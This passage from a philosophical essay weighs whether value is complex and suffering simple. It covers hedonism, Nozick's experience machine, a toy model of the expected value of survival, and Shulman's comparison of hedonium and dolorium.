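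Another reader thought the burden of proof was on Wei Dai. This reader argued that brains contain an enormous amount of detail and very few possible value systems are simple, so expecting ours to be simple would be like expecting all the air in a room to collect in one corner. Wei Dai answered that some of the detail is clearly irrelevant to what people value. A person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing it, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others. We would need a further argument to show that a substantial part of the complexity is relevant, even to the values of people who would rather discard it.

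A third reply was that even utilitarianism, supposedly one of the simplest moral theories, leaves many questions open. If two computers run exactly the same mind, is that one individual or two? Does a program feel ten times as much pleasure because it stores a bigger number in memory? Should we add up happiness or average it, and how do we compare infinite worlds? Different answers lead to very different preferences. Wei Dai conceded that a precise form of utilitarianism might take a lot to specify, but distinguished this from the complexity that comes from having many evolved ends.

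A full description of suffering would also have to say which processes count as pain, how much pain each involves and how many individuals feel it. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, compares the two as algorithms and finds them "fairly symmetric in principle", though with some differences in quality. If he is right, a description of suffering should be about as long as a description of happiness. Good futures would then take longer to describe than bad ones only if they need something besides happiness.

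### Why many people think pleasure isn't enough

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Pluralists believe that several things are good in themselves. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) gives knowledge and virtue as candidates alongside pleasure, and vice as a possible evil alongside pain.

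The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected most readers to refuse. He thought that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

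Some of this reluctance might come from a preference for whatever life we already have, a bias that the philosopher Felipe De Brigard discussed in 2010. Roger Crisp's version of the thought experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing two whole lives that feel exactly the same. One person has real friends and achievements, while the other spends their whole life in a simulation. Hedonism implies that these lives are equally good for the people who live them, which many people find hard to believe.

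DiGiovanni notes that many who believe in complexity of value would consider life in the machine worse than their present lives, discomforts included. This judgment is much stronger than Crisp's version requires. A person could think that reality makes a life 20% better and still plug in if the machine offered twice as much pleasure. Only someone who would refuse no matter how good the experiences were has to think that pleasure without real friends or achievements is worth little.

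Whether an experience is real seems to matter much less for pain. If a machine gave someone decades of simulated torture, that life would be about as bad as one with real torturers.

### Hurka's two worlds

In *Asymmetries in Value* (*Noûs*, 2010), Hurka compares pleasure and pain. He first imagines a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure, like that of the lowest castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He thinks this world may be good, and better than nothing, but not very good. He then imagines a world containing only intense physical pain, which he considers very bad and vastly worse than nothing. DiGiovanni cites this comparison as a reason to think that suffering, unlike value, is simple.

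Giving pain more weight than pleasure could also explain the difference between the worlds. According to Bradford's review of *Drawing Morals*, a collection of Hurka's essays, the paper argues more generally that a pain is a greater evil than a pleasure of the same magnitude is a good. Suppose that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, but a unit of pain counts ten times as much as a unit of pleasure. With ten units in each, the pleasure world is worth +10 and the pain world −100. Hurka's verdicts would then be correct even though value was as simple as disvalue.

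We could try to tell the two explanations apart by adding other goods to the pleasure world. Suppose its inhabitants gain knowledge, friends and projects of their own, while their pleasure stays the same. If the world becomes enormously better, the pleasure on its own was worth little because so much else was missing. If it becomes only slightly better, the different weights of pleasure and pain are the more likely explanation. Both explanations could also be partly right.

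Differences in intensity might also explain some of the contrast. Tomasik writes that in evolved organisms, severe pains tend to be more intense than severe pleasures. When we imagine the two worlds, we may therefore be comparing a strong pleasure with a much stronger pain. Tomasik doesn't think matching the intensities would settle the moral question, because he thinks preventing suffering has an urgency that creating happiness lacks.

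Survey evidence on how people weigh happiness against suffering is mixed. In a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues, people were as positive about creating a new happy person as negative about creating a new unhappy one. But *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points to other answers in the same study, where people thought a life needed considerably more happiness than equally intense suffering to be worthwhile.

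Hurka's verdicts are also weaker than the claims people draw from them. If mindless pleasure is better than nothing, something can be good without meeting every condition for being very good. His second world contains nothing but pain, so its badness implies only that pain is enough to make an otherwise empty world bad. Only the strongest suffering-focused views imply that pain makes every world containing it bad. Woodard notes in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* that something bad in a life need not make the life bad overall, and the same could be true of a future.

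### Whether each good has a matching evil

Philosophers have written much more about what makes a life go well than about "ill-being", or what makes it go badly. Woodard credits Shelly Kagan with pointing out this neglect, and several others have since taken up the subject. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) looks for the most plausible account of ill-being under each of the main theories of wellbeing.

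He first argues that a bad life is more than the absence of a good one. Suppose he is on his way to buy an ice cream when he gets such excruciating back pain that he can't reach the stand. He misses the pleasure of the ice cream, and the pain is a further misfortune.

Mathison then distinguishes differences in weight, such as pain counting for more than equally intense pleasure, from differences in structure, where a condition on one side has no match on the other. He thinks both kinds exist. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds a conjunctive view of wellbeing, on which people are well off when they are happy, informed and autonomous, meaning that their happiness rests on no important mistake and is really their own. Mathison argues that the last two conditions make little sense for the bad side, where misery is enough. Someone who is miserable because he wrongly believes that his child has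 died is still badly off.

Other goods differ in whether they have a bad opposite. Mathison argues that autonomy has none, so even a complete lack of it is neutral in itself. He considers only some of the opposites of knowledge bad. Ignorance is a poor candidate, because everyone is ignorant of infinitely many truths, which would make every life infinitely bad. False belief is a better candidate. He thinks achievement does have a bad opposite, which he calls "anti-achievement". Losing one of these goods can therefore leave a life either neutral or bad in that respect, depending on the good and on what replaces it.

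Good and bad would differ most in structure if they had entirely separate sources, for example if satisfied desires were good and suffering were bad. Mathison considers this possible but unlikely, since he thinks being badly off must have something to do with being well off. The view that value has many sources and disvalue only one comes close to such a theory. DiGiovanni doesn't need a claim that strong. He allows that there could be evils other than suffering, and that loneliness could make physical pain worse, but he thinks pain can be seriously bad without either. Any other evils would only add to the ways the future could be bad.

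Pain's badness may not be simple either. *Pain's Evils* rejects the traditional accounts of why pain is bad in itself and argues that pain is bad because of all the features they propose combined, including that it is unpleasant and that the sufferer dislikes it. The paper also argues that some pains are good in themselves. In *But What Kind of Badness?*, Hookom discusses the pain of grief, which many mourners wouldn't want to be without. He prefers Kant's view that a pain's badness depends on the sufferer's desires. If either account is right, pain is bad only when more than one condition holds. But in agony these conditions nearly always hold together, so this complexity would hardly make terrible suffering rarer.

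### The Anna Karenina principle

Tolstoy opens *Anna Karenina* by saying that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. According to the Anna Karenina principle, some things succeed only if they meet every one of several conditions. Jared Diamond used it to explain why humans have domesticated so few large animals. A suitable animal has to eat food that people can supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity and have a mild temper, among other things. Zebras breed in captivity but are too bad-tempered to domesticate. Sotala and Gloor discuss the principle in connection with the long-term future, as does Vinding (2020) in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*.

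Suppose that an ideal future needs freedom, knowledge, friendship, achievement and variety, and that each has a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The probability of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The future therefore has about an 83% chance of falling short of the ideal, even though each condition is likely to hold.

How much value is lost in those cases depends on how the conditions combine. The table compares a view where each condition adds 20 points of value with a view where an outcome has no value unless it meets all five.

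| Conditions met | Probability | Value if each adds 20 | Value if all five are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 30.9% | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

The average value is 70 on the first view and about 17 on the second. The most likely result is that four of the five conditions hold, which is worth 80 on the first view and nothing on the second. None of these futures has negative value on either view.

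The 17% figure also assumes that the five conditions are independent, but meeting one may make others more likely. For example, free societies may be better at gaining knowledge, and people with friends may achieve more. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the probability of an ideal future would be 70%. If meeting one condition tended to make the others less likely, the probability could be below 17%.

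So far, we know only that 83% of futures fall short of the ideal, not that they are bad. Similarly, an animal that fails Diamond's test for domestication is just a wild animal. Tolstoy's sentence makes failure sound worse because it leaves out families that are neither happy nor unhappy.

Some conditions do bring suffering when they fail. Suppose we replace variety in the list with the absence of severe suffering, also with a probability of 0.7. The ideal is as rare as before, but 30% of futures now contain severe suffering. Another 53% contain no severe suffering but still fall short of the ideal. Even the 30% might be good overall on a symmetric view, if they also contained enough happiness.

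To call all of the 83% bad, we would have to assume that every failure brings enough suffering to outweigh whatever goods remain. DiGiovanni makes a similar but weaker assumption, that most non-ideal futures would contain significant amounts of simple disvalue and little complex value. This prediction could be false even if value is complex and pain is terrible on its own.

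## The argument that simple disvalue lowers the value of survival

If most futures that fall short of the ideal contain a lot of suffering and little complex value, the main reason for optimism about the long-term future is weaker. Christiano, and later Brauner and Grosse-Holz, expect the future to be good because some of our descendants will deliberately try to make it good and hardly anyone will try to make it bad. DiGiovanni points out that many longtermists also think value is complex, and he sees some tension between the two beliefs. If value requires a narrow combination of freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else, a civilization could try hard to make the future good and still produce little of what we would value. Suffering requires no such combination and can arise without anybody trying to cause it.

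### The argument step by step

DiGiovanni's reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs of his essay. Written out as premises and conclusions, it looks like this:

1. A future is very good only if many conditions hold together.
2. Suffering is enough on its own to make a future seriously bad.
3. Most futures that fall short of the ideal contain a significant amount of suffering and little complex value.
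4. So someone who values only the full combination, and who also opposes suffering, should consider most of those futures worse than nothing.
5. Ideal futures are rare, so they make survival good in expectation only if they contain enough value to compensate for the others.
6. So survival is worth less than we would otherwise suppose, and perhaps less than nothing.

DiGiovanni argues that the complexity of value makes survival less valuable, but he leaves open whether survival is worth less than nothing. He thinks complexity pushes the ratio of expected value to expected disvalue "considerably down towards (or below) one". Survival can still be well worth having after that ratio falls. If we expected 10 units of value for each unit of disvalue, and then learned that the true figure was 2, the surplus per unit of disvalue would fall from 9 to 1, but survival would still be good. He also says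 that the future could be good in expectation if the rare ideal futures contain enough value. The whole argument is conditional on value being complex.

None of the premises is a suffering-focused view. DiGiovanni defends such views in the first half of his essay, but he offers the argument from complexity to people who reject them. Someone could believe that a flourishing civilization fully makes up for the suffering in it, and still worry that very few surviving civilizations would flourish in the right way. (On the strongest suffering-focused views the argument is hardly needed.)

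In the discussion of Chi's version of the argument, a commenter called calebp objected to the claim that suffering is enough. calebp couldn't see why evils should be simpler than goods, since complex goods such as friendship and love have equally complex opposites in hostility and hatred. Michael St. Jules replied that such complex evils do exist, but that almost everyone agrees that one simple thing, extreme suffering, can be extremely bad. He thinks there is much less agreement that anything equally simple could be as good as extreme suffering is bad.

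Chi drew a slightly different conclusion from DiGiovanni's, arguing that if complex goods take much more energy to produce than extreme pain does, the worst possible futures could be much worse than the best ones are good. Another commenter, River, objected that this compares extremes, while expected value depends on what is likely. If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best one is good, but the best is a thousand times as likely, the best future adds a hundred times as much to the expected value as the worst one subtracts. Chi agreed and said the aim was only to rebut the assumption that the range of possible futures is symmetric.

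River's objection doesn't apply directly to DiGiovanni's argument, which is about most futures and not just the worst ones. But it shows how much his argument depends on the prediction that futures short of the ideal will usually contain significant suffering and little complex value.

### A model with invented numbers

A small illustrative model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. All its numbers except one ratio are invented.

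Let *a* be the share of all resources that future agents use to create value, and *b* the share they use to create disvalue. Let *s* stand for accidental suffering, measured by the share of resources that would cause the same amount if someone used them for that purpose. Finally, let *w* be the share of the intended value that really counts. A unit of resources that fully succeeds in creating value scores +1, a unit spent on creating disvalue scores −1, and extinction scores 0. The expected value of survival is then

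EV = *a* × *w* − *b* − *s*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.40, *b* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.05. The ratio of *a* to *b* matches Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess of 40 to 1. The other 59% of resources go to things we are neutral about, and any suffering they cause is included in *s*. If all the intended value counts, *w* is 1 and the result is 0.40 − 0.01 − 0.05 = +0.34. The result falls to zero when 0.40 × *w* equals 0.06, which means *w* is 0.15, so survival is worth having as long as more than 15% of the intended value counts.

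That sounds like a comfortable margin, but a believer in complex value might put *w* much lower. To see why, split *w* into two parts. With probability *q*, the people trying to create value reach the ideal, and everything they make counts in full. Otherwise they end up with a lesser future, where people are happy but something important is missing, and each unit of effort is worth only a fraction *r* of what it would have been worth in the ideal. So

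*w* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Suppose the chance of reaching the ideal is 5%. If a merely happy future is worth nothing, *r* is 0, *w* is 0.05, and the expected value of survival is 0.40 × 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.04. If a merely happy future is worth a fifth of the ideal, *w* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the expected value is about +0.04. The table gives results for some other combinations.

| Chance of reaching the ideal (*q*) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
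|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| 5% | −0.04 | just below 0 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| 20% | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.18 |

When the ideal is rare, its exact probability matters less than the worth of everything else. In the column for *r* = 0.5, raising the chance of the ideal from 1% to 20% adds only 0.04. In the row for 5%, raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.19 and changes the sign. With a 5% chance of the ideal, survival breaks even when a merely happy future is worth slightly more than a tenth of the ideal one. Once the chance is above 15%, survival has positive expected value even if merely happy futures are worth nothing. (On a fussy view, where only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable, *q* will be small unless people can steer towards that range.)

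In the model, a large lead in altruistic effort can also disappear. If *w* is 0.05, the 40 to 1 lead of altruistic over anti-altruistic effort becomes only 2 to 1 in results, because 0.40 × 0.05 is 0.02 and *b* is 0.01. At DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1, *b* is 0.04, so the deliberate disvalue would be twice the value that counts, and survival would be bad even without accidents.

### How much a merely happy future is worth

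DiGiovanni's argument is about someone "who cares only about complex value, yet still opposes simple disvalue". In the model, this person sets *r* at 0. Most pluralists can set it higher because they count pleasure as one good among several. They can say that a future with only pleasure has part of what matters, much as Hurka thought a world of mindless pleasure might be better than nothing.

There are also many steps between mindless pleasure and the ideal. Lukas Gloor, who wrote a paper on astronomical suffering with Sotala, described one in a comment on Chi's post. In it, everyone lives a varied, happy life in a private experience machine, but all the lives follow much the same template. The other characters exist only as responses to the person in the machine, and their memories of what they did offscreen are fake. Gloor considers this a step up from brains wired for constant pleasure,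 but he thinks at least some people would consider it far from the best we could do, because they want real contact with other minds.

The expected value of survival therefore depends heavily on which lesser future a civilization would end up with. Suppose that wired brains are worth 5% of the ideal and Gloor's private machines are worth 30%. With a 5% chance of the ideal, the expected value of survival is about −0.02 if the usual alternative is wired brains and about +0.07 if it is private machines. A real society that missed the ideal might still have real friendships and real knowledge, though less of both than it could have had. By most people's standards, that society would be worth more than wired brains or private machines.

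St. Jules gives a reason to set *r* lower. Many people would place little value on someone's joy at being loved if the partner was pretending, or was a simulation without feelings. He suggests that a happy life alone in an experience machine might therefore not be very good, though simulated torture would still be very bad.

This is a plausible judgment about such cases, but believing that value is complex doesn't commit anyone to it. Suppose we agree that the ideal is ten times as good as a merely happy future. We could mean that a unit of the ideal makes up for an equal unit of suffering, while a unit of simple happiness makes up for only a tenth of one. Or we could mean that a unit of simple happiness makes up for an equal unit of suffering, while a unit of the ideal makes up for ten. On both readings, happiness alone falls far short of the best future. With a 5% chance of the ideal, the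 first gives an expected value just below zero. The second gives *w* = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 and an expected value of +0.52, which is higher than if we had never believed in complex value.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that simple happiness is worth little compared with simple suffering, which doesn't follow from its being worth little compared with the ideal. DiGiovanni accepts something close to this in a footnote, where he writes that the argument is less persuasive for people who think simple value and simple disvalue cancel out, even if they think simple value is far from optimal. He answers that complexity should still make us less confident that deliberately created value will dominate the future. That seems right for anyone who thinks happiness counts for less than an equal amount of suffering. But if happiness counts as much as suffering and the ideal is better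 still, complexity gives no reason to lower the estimate, provided the altruists can produce simple happiness whenever the ideal is out of reach.

DiGiovanni claims that many believers in complex value would rather keep their present lives than enter Nozick's experience machine. The claim is based on conversations and various posts, so we don't know how common this preference is. The two lives being compared could also both have a value well above zero. To find *r*, we would have to ask how much simple pain a person would accept in return for simple pleasure. Someone who would accept an hour of pain for ten hours of equally intense but mindless pleasure, and for no less, gives an hour of the pleasure a tenth of the weight of an hour of the pain. That person is almost exactly at the model's break-even point.

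### People who think happiness is enough

For a hedonist, the merely happy future isn't missing anything, so *r* and *w* are both 1 and the model gives +0.34. At the start of his essay, DiGiovanni grants that reducing extinction risk is probably good in expectation on utilitarian views that recognize a single source of value and don't give suffering much more weight than happiness.

He makes two further points to hedonists. The first is that happiness, under present human psychology, may also need many things to go right. Loneliness at work or a bad back can make someone miserable even if they have good health, money and a loving family. DiGiovanni thinks this is a milder form of the problem with complex value, and that it would probably matter less for digital minds, since we might be able to design them to be happy under almost any conditions.

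The other point is that hedonists' argument against other goods can also be used against happiness. Most people believe that knowledge or achievement is good in itself. Hedonists think they are mistaken, and say that we value knowledge because it is useful and confuse this with its being good in itself. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view can say the same about happiness. Perhaps we value pleasure because it distracts us from pain and relieves our cravings, and wrongly conclude that it is good apart from any relief. DiGiovanni argues that hedonists can't dismiss this simply because happiness seems good to them, because they already reject the equally sincere reports of people to whom knowledge seems good.

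The comparison gives hedonists some reason to explain why they trust one intuition and not the other. They might say, for example, that we are directly acquainted with how good pleasure feels, in a way that we are not with the goodness of knowledge. Elsewhere in the essay, DiGiovanni allows that some experiences may be self-evidently good, but replies that their goodness still might not be able to cancel out bad experiences. At this point, however, the dispute is about whether to accept a suffering-focused view. A hedonist who was persuaded would change their mind about survival because of the weight of suffering, not the complexity of value.

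Hedonists might have a different reason to worry. The model assumes that 40% of resources go towards creating value, but future altruists may want to create complex value. They might build libraries, protect wildernesses and give people difficult projects. Hedonists who doubted that such a world would be happy would have to lower *w*, because less of the altruists' effort would produce pleasure.

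Someone might give some credence to hedonism and otherwise think that merely happy futures are worth nothing. If we average *r* across the two views and the chance of the ideal is 5%, an 11% credence in hedonism is enough to raise the expected value of survival just above zero. This calculation treats a unit of suffering as equally bad on both views, and philosophers disagree about whether we can compare moral theories in this way. But it suggests that the negative result requires considerable confidence that happiness alone has very little value.

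### Views based on preferences

Chi suggests that another asymmetry arises if what matters is whether people get what they want, rather than whether they are happy. If every satisfied preference adds value, the best thing to do with the universe might be to fill it with people whose strongest desire is for green cubes and then supply the cubes, which Chi finds bizarre. But creating the same people and withholding the cubes seems bad. One view that accommodates both reactions is anti-frustrationism, which holds that a frustrated preference is bad but that creating a new preference and satisfying it is neutral.

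St. Jules adds a case about people who already exist. Suppose I could reprogram you to stop caring about your family and care far more intensely about having a green cube, which I would then give you. You object now, but you would be very grateful afterwards. If we add up satisfied preferences and subtract frustrated ones, the reprogramming benefits you as long as the new satisfaction is large enough. St. Jules considers this a reason to prefer views on which satisfying new preferences can't make up for overriding the old ones.

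In the model, anti-frustrationism sets *w* at 0 for people we bring into existence, since satisfying their preferences adds no value. If *b* and *s* are counted as frustrated preferences, the expected value of survival would then be −0.06 however well the altruists succeeded. This is a much stronger result than the one from complexity, and it comes from a view that DiGiovanni classes as suffering-focused. People who care about preferences don't have to accept that view, and could instead give credit only to some kinds of preference, such as those a person would keep after reflection. Chi feels much less strongly about this argument than about the one from complexity, and says there are many ways around it.

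### How much better the ideal could be

In the model so far, a unit of resources in the ideal future does as much good as a unit spent on causing suffering does harm. DiGiovanni allows that the ideal could be better than that. Let *M* be the value of a unit of resources in the ideal future, and now measure both *M* and *r* against a unit of suffering. Then *w* becomes *q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × *r*. If merely happy futures are worth nothing, survival breaks even at an *M* of 3 with a 5% chance of the ideal, 15 with a 1% chance, and 150 with a 0.1% chance.

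Whether *M* could be that high depends partly on how good complex lives can be. One reader on the forum LessWrong, where Chi also published the post, suspected that complex goods outweigh both simple goods and simple evils. In the reader's own experience, joy, satisfaction and optimism were far more durable than simple pleasures and pains, and the reader thought that even depression and worry don't usually make a life bad overall. Someone else replied that this could be true today without being much evidence of what powerful agents could do. A civilization trying to create complex value might be unable to produce as much of it as another could produce of simple disvalue.

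Later in the same thread, two readers disagreed about how much happiness could make up for extreme suffering. The reader who trusted complex goods thought that a year in the greatest possible heaven might make up for a year in the worst possible hell, but was wary of relying on that guess. Their opponent wouldn't accept the year in hell even for a thousand years in heaven, and said they would refuse 300 years of an overwhelmingly good and complex life if it came with ten more years of severe depression. The opponent thought the difference might come from how much suffering each of them had experienced. The first reader replied that everyone's range of experience is unique, and doubted that such judgments could be added up across people at all.

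Chi thinks fairly few people believe that the best happiness is much better than the worst suffering is bad. Many people's best guess is that the two are equal, and where they are unsure, they mostly suspect that suffering is worse. This affects the model through *b* and *s*. Suppose someone gives equal credence to suffering counting the same as happiness and to it counting ten times as much. On average, suffering then counts 5.5 times as much, the bad side of the model grows from 0.06 to 0.33, and *w* has to be above about 0.83 for survival to be good. As with the person unsure about hedonism, the result depends on comparing units across moral views, and here the comparison favours pessimism.

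A commenter objected that the opposite view isn't as rare as Chi supposed. In a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, about 10% of respondents preferred a gamble between heaven and hell, with less than an even chance of heaven, to not existing. These people apparently consider heaven better than hell is bad. But about 6% of respondents said they would prefer the certainty of hell to not existing, so some of these answers may reflect a wish to exist no matter what or a careless reading of the question. The readers of one blog also aren't a representative sample of people in general.

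*M* measures value per unit of resources, not per life, so it also depends on how many resources complex value takes to produce. DiGiovanni thinks it could take a great many. Simulated worlds could in principle contain real relationships between real minds, he says, but they would require far more resources than just making minds happy. If the ideal took a thousand times as many resources to produce as an equal amount of suffering, *M* would be 0.001, and even a civilization that always reached the ideal would create almost no value in the model's terms.

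That would be decisive for someone who values only the full combination, but it would matter much less for a pluralist who gives simple happiness partial worth. If a unit of resources could produce either 0.001 units of value through the ideal or 0.2 through simple happiness, altruists who shared the pluralist's values would choose simple happiness. Then *w* would be 0.2 and survival would be worth +0.02.

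### Where the accidental suffering comes from

The remaining number is *s*, the suffering that nobody intends. Suppose again that the chance of the ideal is 5%, that merely happy futures are worth nothing, and that altruistic effort leads by 40 to 1. Deliberate effort then produces 0.02 of value and 0.01 of disvalue. The total is negative only because the model subtracts another 0.05 for accidental suffering. If *s* were below 0.01, survival would be good even for this very demanding person. For survival to be bad, *s* would have to be above about 0.09 for someone who thinks a merely happy future is worth a fifth of the ideal, and above 0.39 for a hedonist.

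We can't infer how large *s* is from the complexity of value or the simplicity of disvalue. DiGiovanni bases his prediction of significant suffering on separate evidence about animals, artificial minds and the values that tend to spread. That evidence may be good, but the argument then depends largely on it. Two people could agree that value is complex and that pain is terrible on its own, and still disagree about the value of survival because one expects future civilizations to cause little accidental suffering and the other expects a lot.

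The simplicity of disvalue might help to keep *s* low. Chi notes that people disagree more about what is good than about what is bad, and that nearly everyone thinks suffering is bad. Future altruists who couldn't agree on the ideal might still agree on preventing suffering, and they wouldn't need a long list of conditions to identify it. Suppose they moved an eighth of their effort, or 5% of all resources, to prevention and removed four fifths of the accidental suffering. If merely happy futures are worth nothing, the expected value of survival would rise from −0.04 to just below zero. Each unit of resources they moved would prevent 0.8 units of disvalue instead of creating an expected 0.05 units of value. The people whose values make the argument strongest would therefore have the most reason to work on prevention first.

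They might not do so, however. One LessWrong reader doubted that everyone thinks suffering is bad, except as a truism, since in Christian theology, for example, suffering can be necessary to reach the best states a person can attain. People may also agree that suffering is bad but do little about it when it is a by-product of something they want, as with factory farming.

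## Whether happiness and suffering cost the same to produce

The estimates so far have mostly assumed that a unit of resources can create as much value as disvalue. People who defend this assumption often point to Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* In it he compares how much pleasure and how much pain a civilization could get from a joule of energy with the best possible hardware for each.

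### Hedonium and dolorium

Shulman uses the term hedonium for computing hardware at the limit of what technology can achieve, running software that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. He calls the same hardware dolorium if its software produces as much pain as possible per unit of energy. *H* is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and *D* is the number of units of pain that dolorium yields per joule.

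Shulman is writing for hedonists who add up pleasure and subtract pain. If a civilization that settles the galaxy spends more than a trivial share of its energy on hedonium or dolorium, these hedonists can estimate the value of settlement as

*H* × (energy spent on hedonium) − *D* × (energy spent on dolorium).

The formula leaves out everything else, even computers built for other tasks, as negligible by comparison.

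Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal by default. If a pain counts only when the sufferer can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, then pleasure would have to meet the same requirements, so neither should need more machinery than the other. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik lists many parallels between happiness and suffering. Pain makes an animal less inclined to repeat what it did, and pleasure makes it more inclined. Both leave strong memories and prompt plans, either to end the experience or to prolong it. Some parts don't match, since stress hormones aren't simply the reverse of the hormones that go with pleasure. But Tomasik doubts that such bodily changes are most of what makes suffering bad, and a designer could presumably leave them out.

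Similar machinery is a reason to expect that pleasure and pain take similar resources to produce, but only a weak reason to expect that they take equal resources. If we know nothing about two strangers, we have no reason to think either is taller, but they probably aren't exactly the same height. Likewise, even if we don't know whether pleasure or pain takes more resources to produce, the difference could be large in either direction.

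### What evolved animals can tell us

The worst pains people feel seem much stronger than the best pleasures, which seems to count against *H* = *D*. Shulman's explanation is that death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sex act increases it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that the relevant quantity is how much reproductive success an animal can gain or lose per second. A few moments in a fire can eliminate all the offspring it would otherwise have had. A single meal matters much less, since starving takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. The evolutionary pressure to make burns agonizing was therefore stronger than the pressure to make food ecstatic.

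Evolution also limits pleasure. We enjoy food less once we are full, and boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure we get from anything repeated. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could remove these limits and build minds whose pleasures were as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing.

A reader called Gwern objected in the comments on Shulman's post that far more states of a body are deadly than healthy, so pleasure should be harder to produce than pain. Horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating the right nerves. The reply in the thread was that evolution produced this wiring too. An animal can detect damage at a particular spot on its body, while most of what is good for it is harder to identify, so pain got more direct connections, which artificial minds wouldn't need to copy.

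Vinding answers this kind of reasoning in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He mostly accepts that, from moment to moment, avoiding the worst outcomes mattered more to our ancestors than attaining the best ones. He is less sure that pleasure drew them towards food and mates. They might instead have had cravings that bothered them until they ate or mated. If all motivation works like that, there may be no state better than complete contentment, and some followers of Epicurus held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Taken literally, this view would make *H* zero, because no hardware could produce anything better than neutral.

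Most people who have enjoyed a piece of music would find that hard to accept. Vinding's simpler objection is that Shulman writes "by symmetry" without arguing for the symmetry. Shulman does mention the matching requirements for reflection, memory and decisions, but these make a symmetry plausible mainly to someone who already thinks of pleasure as pain with the sign reversed.

Vinding also argues that intense suffering could remain useful. If it helped animals survive and reproduce, it may do the same for digital minds in a competitive future, and the most motivated workers might be those capable of the worst suffering. This could greatly increase the suffering that civilizations cause by accident. It doesn't affect whether *H* = *D*, because nobody expects hedonium or dolorium to do any work.

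Shulman suspects that someone who had experienced both extremes would weight suffering less heavily relative to happiness than people tend to now. Vinding replies that we are also far from the worst possible suffering, and that we don't know which extreme is further away. Both points seem fair, and together they suggest that human experience is a poor guide to the ratio of *H* to *D*.

### What counts as a unit

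Knutsson (2017) doubts that we can assess the claim that *H* equals *D*, because Shulman doesn't say what a unit of pleasure or pain is. If someone asked whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, we could call the units "fearons" and "pridons", but we would have no idea how to compare them. Better instruments wouldn't help, because it is unclear whether pleasure and pain come in quantities that we can subtract from each other.

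One proposal is to measure an experience in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person can detect. Volunteers might be able to report each time a mild pain became noticeably worse, and we could count the steps up from neutral. Knutsson replies that this is already imprecise for humans, and more so for fish. With future hardware, the count would depend on what a machine had to do for us to say it had noticed a difference. Engineers who wanted a high count could build a machine that registered a huge number of tiny steps, but we might not think it suffered more than a person in agony who registered fewer.

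Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If he is right, subtracting one from the other makes sense, but we still wouldn't know whether equal amounts of each take the same resources to produce. Temperatures above and below freezing are on a single scale too, and heating a room by five degrees rarely takes the same energy as cooling it by five.

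Measuring happiness and suffering on a common scale also requires a zero point. Tomasik describes a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure that exactly offsets the pain of a reward of 0.3, and the program would accept the pair in place of two neutral rewards. The best and worst rewards are then equally far from neutral. But nothing in such a simple program establishes that 0.5 is neutral. If neutral were 0.8, the worst reward would be four times as far from it as the best, and if every reward took the same energy to process, *D* would be four times *H*. The program's choices would be the same either way. Tomasik thinks the line between good and bad experiences should be clearer in minds like ours, because we can compare a new experience with familiar ones such as eating chocolate.

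In another essay, *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik lists several ways to measure the intensity of an experience. We could ask people to rate it, examine how much brain activity it involves, or study the trade-offs that animals make. Shulman relies on measures like the last two when he says the symmetry seems to hold given data on agents' choices and the quantity of "neuron-equivalents" involved.

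Each of these measures has a problem. If a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain are defined as the same amount of neural activity, then *H* = *D* is close to true by definition, because equal activity takes roughly equal energy. But we still wouldn't know whether equal activity is equally good and bad, which is what we wanted to learn by defining the units. As for choices, Knutsson asks Shulman to explain how the data support *H* = *D*. Today we can observe only the choices of humans and other animals, and Shulman himself considers their pleasures and pains a misleading guide to what is possible.

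Even with a perfect unit, we would not know how intense the experiences were. Hedonium produces the largest total of pleasure per joule, which might come from vast numbers of mildly contented minds. *H* could therefore equal *D* even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. This doesn't matter to a hedonist who cares only about totals, but it matters a lot to anyone who thinks that the most intense suffering is especially important to prevent.

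### The cost of finding the design

*H* and *D* measure running costs. Knutsson notes that they omit the cost of creating the hardware and its software, and that dolorium might be cheaper or easier to create than hedonium.

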